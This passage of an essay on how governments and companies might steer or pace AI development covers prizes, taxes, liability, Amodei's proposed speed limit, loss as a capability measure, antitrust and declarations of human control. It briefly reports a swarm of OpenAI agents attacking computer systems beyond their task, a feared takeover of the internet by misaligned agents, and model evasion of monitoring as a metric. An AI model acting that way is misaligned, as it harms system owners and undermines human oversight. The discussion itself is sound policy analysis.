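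Prizes work best when the sponsor can describe success but doesn't know how to achieve it. In 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best entry travelled less than eight miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University won $2 million. Nobody knows how fast the technology would have advanced without the race. Better evidence comes from English agricultural prizes between 1839 and 1939, whose sponsors rotated the subject on a fixed schedule rather than by what was popular. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) found that the prizes attracted many more entries and that medals had a larger effect than money.

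Public data can bring new subjects into research. When the United States made images from its Landsat satellites cheaper and easier to share, scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained the most. Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan (2020) found that newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and introduced new topics. Landsat already had images of those regions, but a government that wants AI research on rare diseases may first have to pay for medical scans to be collected. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot program in 2024 that gives academics access to computing for AI, but computing power alone would do less to bring in new subjects, because researchers who already have large datasets can make the most use of it.

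Taxes can change what companies invent if they apply to one technology and not another. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that a 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with roughly 10% more patents for cleaner cars and 7% fewer for conventional engines. In April 2026, OpenAI asked Washington to tax AI-driven profits, according to The Rundown AI. Such a tax could pay for redistribution, but if it took the same share of profits from a cancer drug and an advertising system, it would give companies little reason to develop one instead of the other.

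Liability makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, which favors safer products but can also discourage useful ones. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell substantially after patients with failed implants sued the companies that had supplied the plastics. The developer of a general AI model is in a similar position, because it supplies a component of products it does not control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that AI companies should remain liable even if they comply with safety laws, and that liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

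Research funding cannot bring about some changes of direction. Laatsit, Grillitsch and Fünfschilling (2025) argue in *Great expectations* that innovation policy has limits as a tool for addressing society's problems. For example, a government can fund better ways to detect fraud, but to stop benefits agencies from using an unfair method, it has to change the rules for those agencies.

### Calls to slow the frontier

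Governments could also slow the development of the most advanced AI to give people time to decide what direction it should take. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open statement that AI company employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Its signatories included Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

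In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow down. He worried that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

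In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

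Policymakers could require a waiting period before each new model can help build the next. This would limit the number of generations per year, even if all other work took no time. The maximum would be 26 with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Today's models take months to develop, so a 14-day wait would make little difference now, but it would matter more as development got faster. A company could weaken the rule by calling a new model a minor update, so the law would need to define what counts as new.

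Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These steps show that a company can slow down a little on its own. Persuading others has been harder. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

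### A limit needs a measure

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

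They did suggest a measure, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. If it assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct words in a three-word passage, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

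Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and work as agents. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives the figures for several OpenAI models along with an index of their capabilities:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
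|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the loss figure by changing how they train and test their models. His third is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A rule meant to control the pace of research would then also change its direction.

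Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare trends across companies but not the loss values themselves, and a common limit would require a shared test. Kaplan favors combining several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also proposed using loss together with other measurements, so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

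### Why companies cannot simply agree

American antitrust law makes an agreement of this kind risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict when competitors agree to limit output. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low prices would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

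The companies have safer options than a private agreement. They may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds all of them. Each could also set its own limit, as Pachocki suggested, though a court might suspect a hidden agreement if the limits matched too closely. The government can also protect companies that coordinate for a specific purpose, as it did for medical suppliers during the pandemic in 2020. If an agency set the limit, someone accountable to voters would also have approved it, which a private agreement would not ensure.

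### Declarations that people must stay in control

Political leaders have begun to say that people must control AI. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree on this permanently. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Catherine Thorbecke compares their accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

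| Statement | What it would require | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | A proposal without an agreed text |
| US account of the Shenzhen talks | Some "joint guardrails", not specified | A spoken statement |
| China's account of the same talks | AI "always under human control" | A political statement |
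| US Treasury Secretary's account | People always involved in military decisions made with AI | In no written statement from the talks |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, announced in September 2026 | Talks and reports about incidents | A political arrangement, with no known duty to change any system |

None of these statements creates a legal duty for a company. The binding rules on human involvement, such as the GDPR, are domestic or European and cover particular decisions rather than AI as a whole. Declarations can still help lead to a treaty, and a channel for reporting incidents could be useful long before a treaty exists.

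"Human control" also leaves open which people are in control and what they want. A police force that uses facial recognition to find protesters may have complete control over its system. A declaration would affect the direction of AI only if it also limited what governments and companies may do with that control.

### Governments can choose badly, and companies can influence the choice

Japan's government spent more than $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer for AI based on logical rules. The machines had few customers, and AI research later turned to neural networks. Canada took a much smaller risk from 2004, when CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, began supporting a group around Geoffrey Hinton that studied neural networks, which most researchers then considered unpromising.

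The two cases illustrate the advantage of supporting several alternatives and keeping each commitment small enough to abandon. They cannot prove that small programs are better, and people remember CIFAR's program because it succeeded. Cantner and Werker recommend this kind of experimentation, but a method may need a large share of the support to achieve lock-in. A government that divides 200 equally among four methods may not give any of them enough to become self-sustaining.

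Companies can also use steering to their advantage. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. A limit that stopped everyone at today's level would protect the leader. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI executives' support for Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who helped write OpenAI's proposal for limits, has been a prominent donor to the committee.

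A rule can be good even if a company has an interest in it. Airlines and their passengers both benefit from public confidence in safety rules, for example. But a legislature should get its technical advice from people without a stake in the outcome, and ask whether smaller competitors could comply. It should be equally cautious about subsidies, because recipients have a strong incentive to report that the new direction still needs support.

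### Rivals may not wait

A country that slows its own companies could lose its lead to one that does not. If it is six months ahead and a limit on the pace of development sets it back three months each year, the lead lasts two years. Anthropic argues that an international pause would be harder to verify than arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The computers used for training also have many legitimate uses, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

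Supporters of pacing reply that a country can slow its rivals as well as itself. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports tighter controls on chips. This answer depends on how well the controls work. If rivals develop their own chips or need fewer, there will be less time for precautions.

The objection applies to some policies far more than to others. A country gives up little of its lead in AI by paying for data on rare diseases or reserving grants for fieldwork. It may even gain from research that its rivals neglect. These policies can therefore go ahead without an international agreement, but strict limits on the most capable models probably need one.

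### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should try to control the direction of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because people, organizations and laws adapt slowly even when inventions come fast. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for errors.

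Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. A government would strengthen defenses against cyberattacks, collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers and train its own experts. These measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They oppose efforts to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, because such rules are hard to enforce and concentrate power. If everyone depended on a few approved models, a flaw in one could also do more damage.

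Their argument has an advantage over most proposals for steering because it does not require anyone to predict the best direction. It also fits the lock-in example, where the difficulty of changing course rises with the number of adopters rather than the power of the technology. If organizations adopt AI slowly, waiting does little harm and a government can use the time to learn.

Amodei disputes the timetable. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right, society may face an attack before it has built its defenses. His forecast is uncertain, but slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect against agents that spread without permission. AI companies have also adopted their own tools much faster than hospitals could, so the direction of AI research may become hard to change while the rest of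 the economy is still deciding whether to adopt AI.

Resilience also does little for people who lose out because useful research was never done. Better cyber defenses will not produce a treatment for a neglected disease, and incident reports will not show that it is missing. A government can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case on accidents and misuse and still decide to spend some of its research money where companies have little reason to invest.
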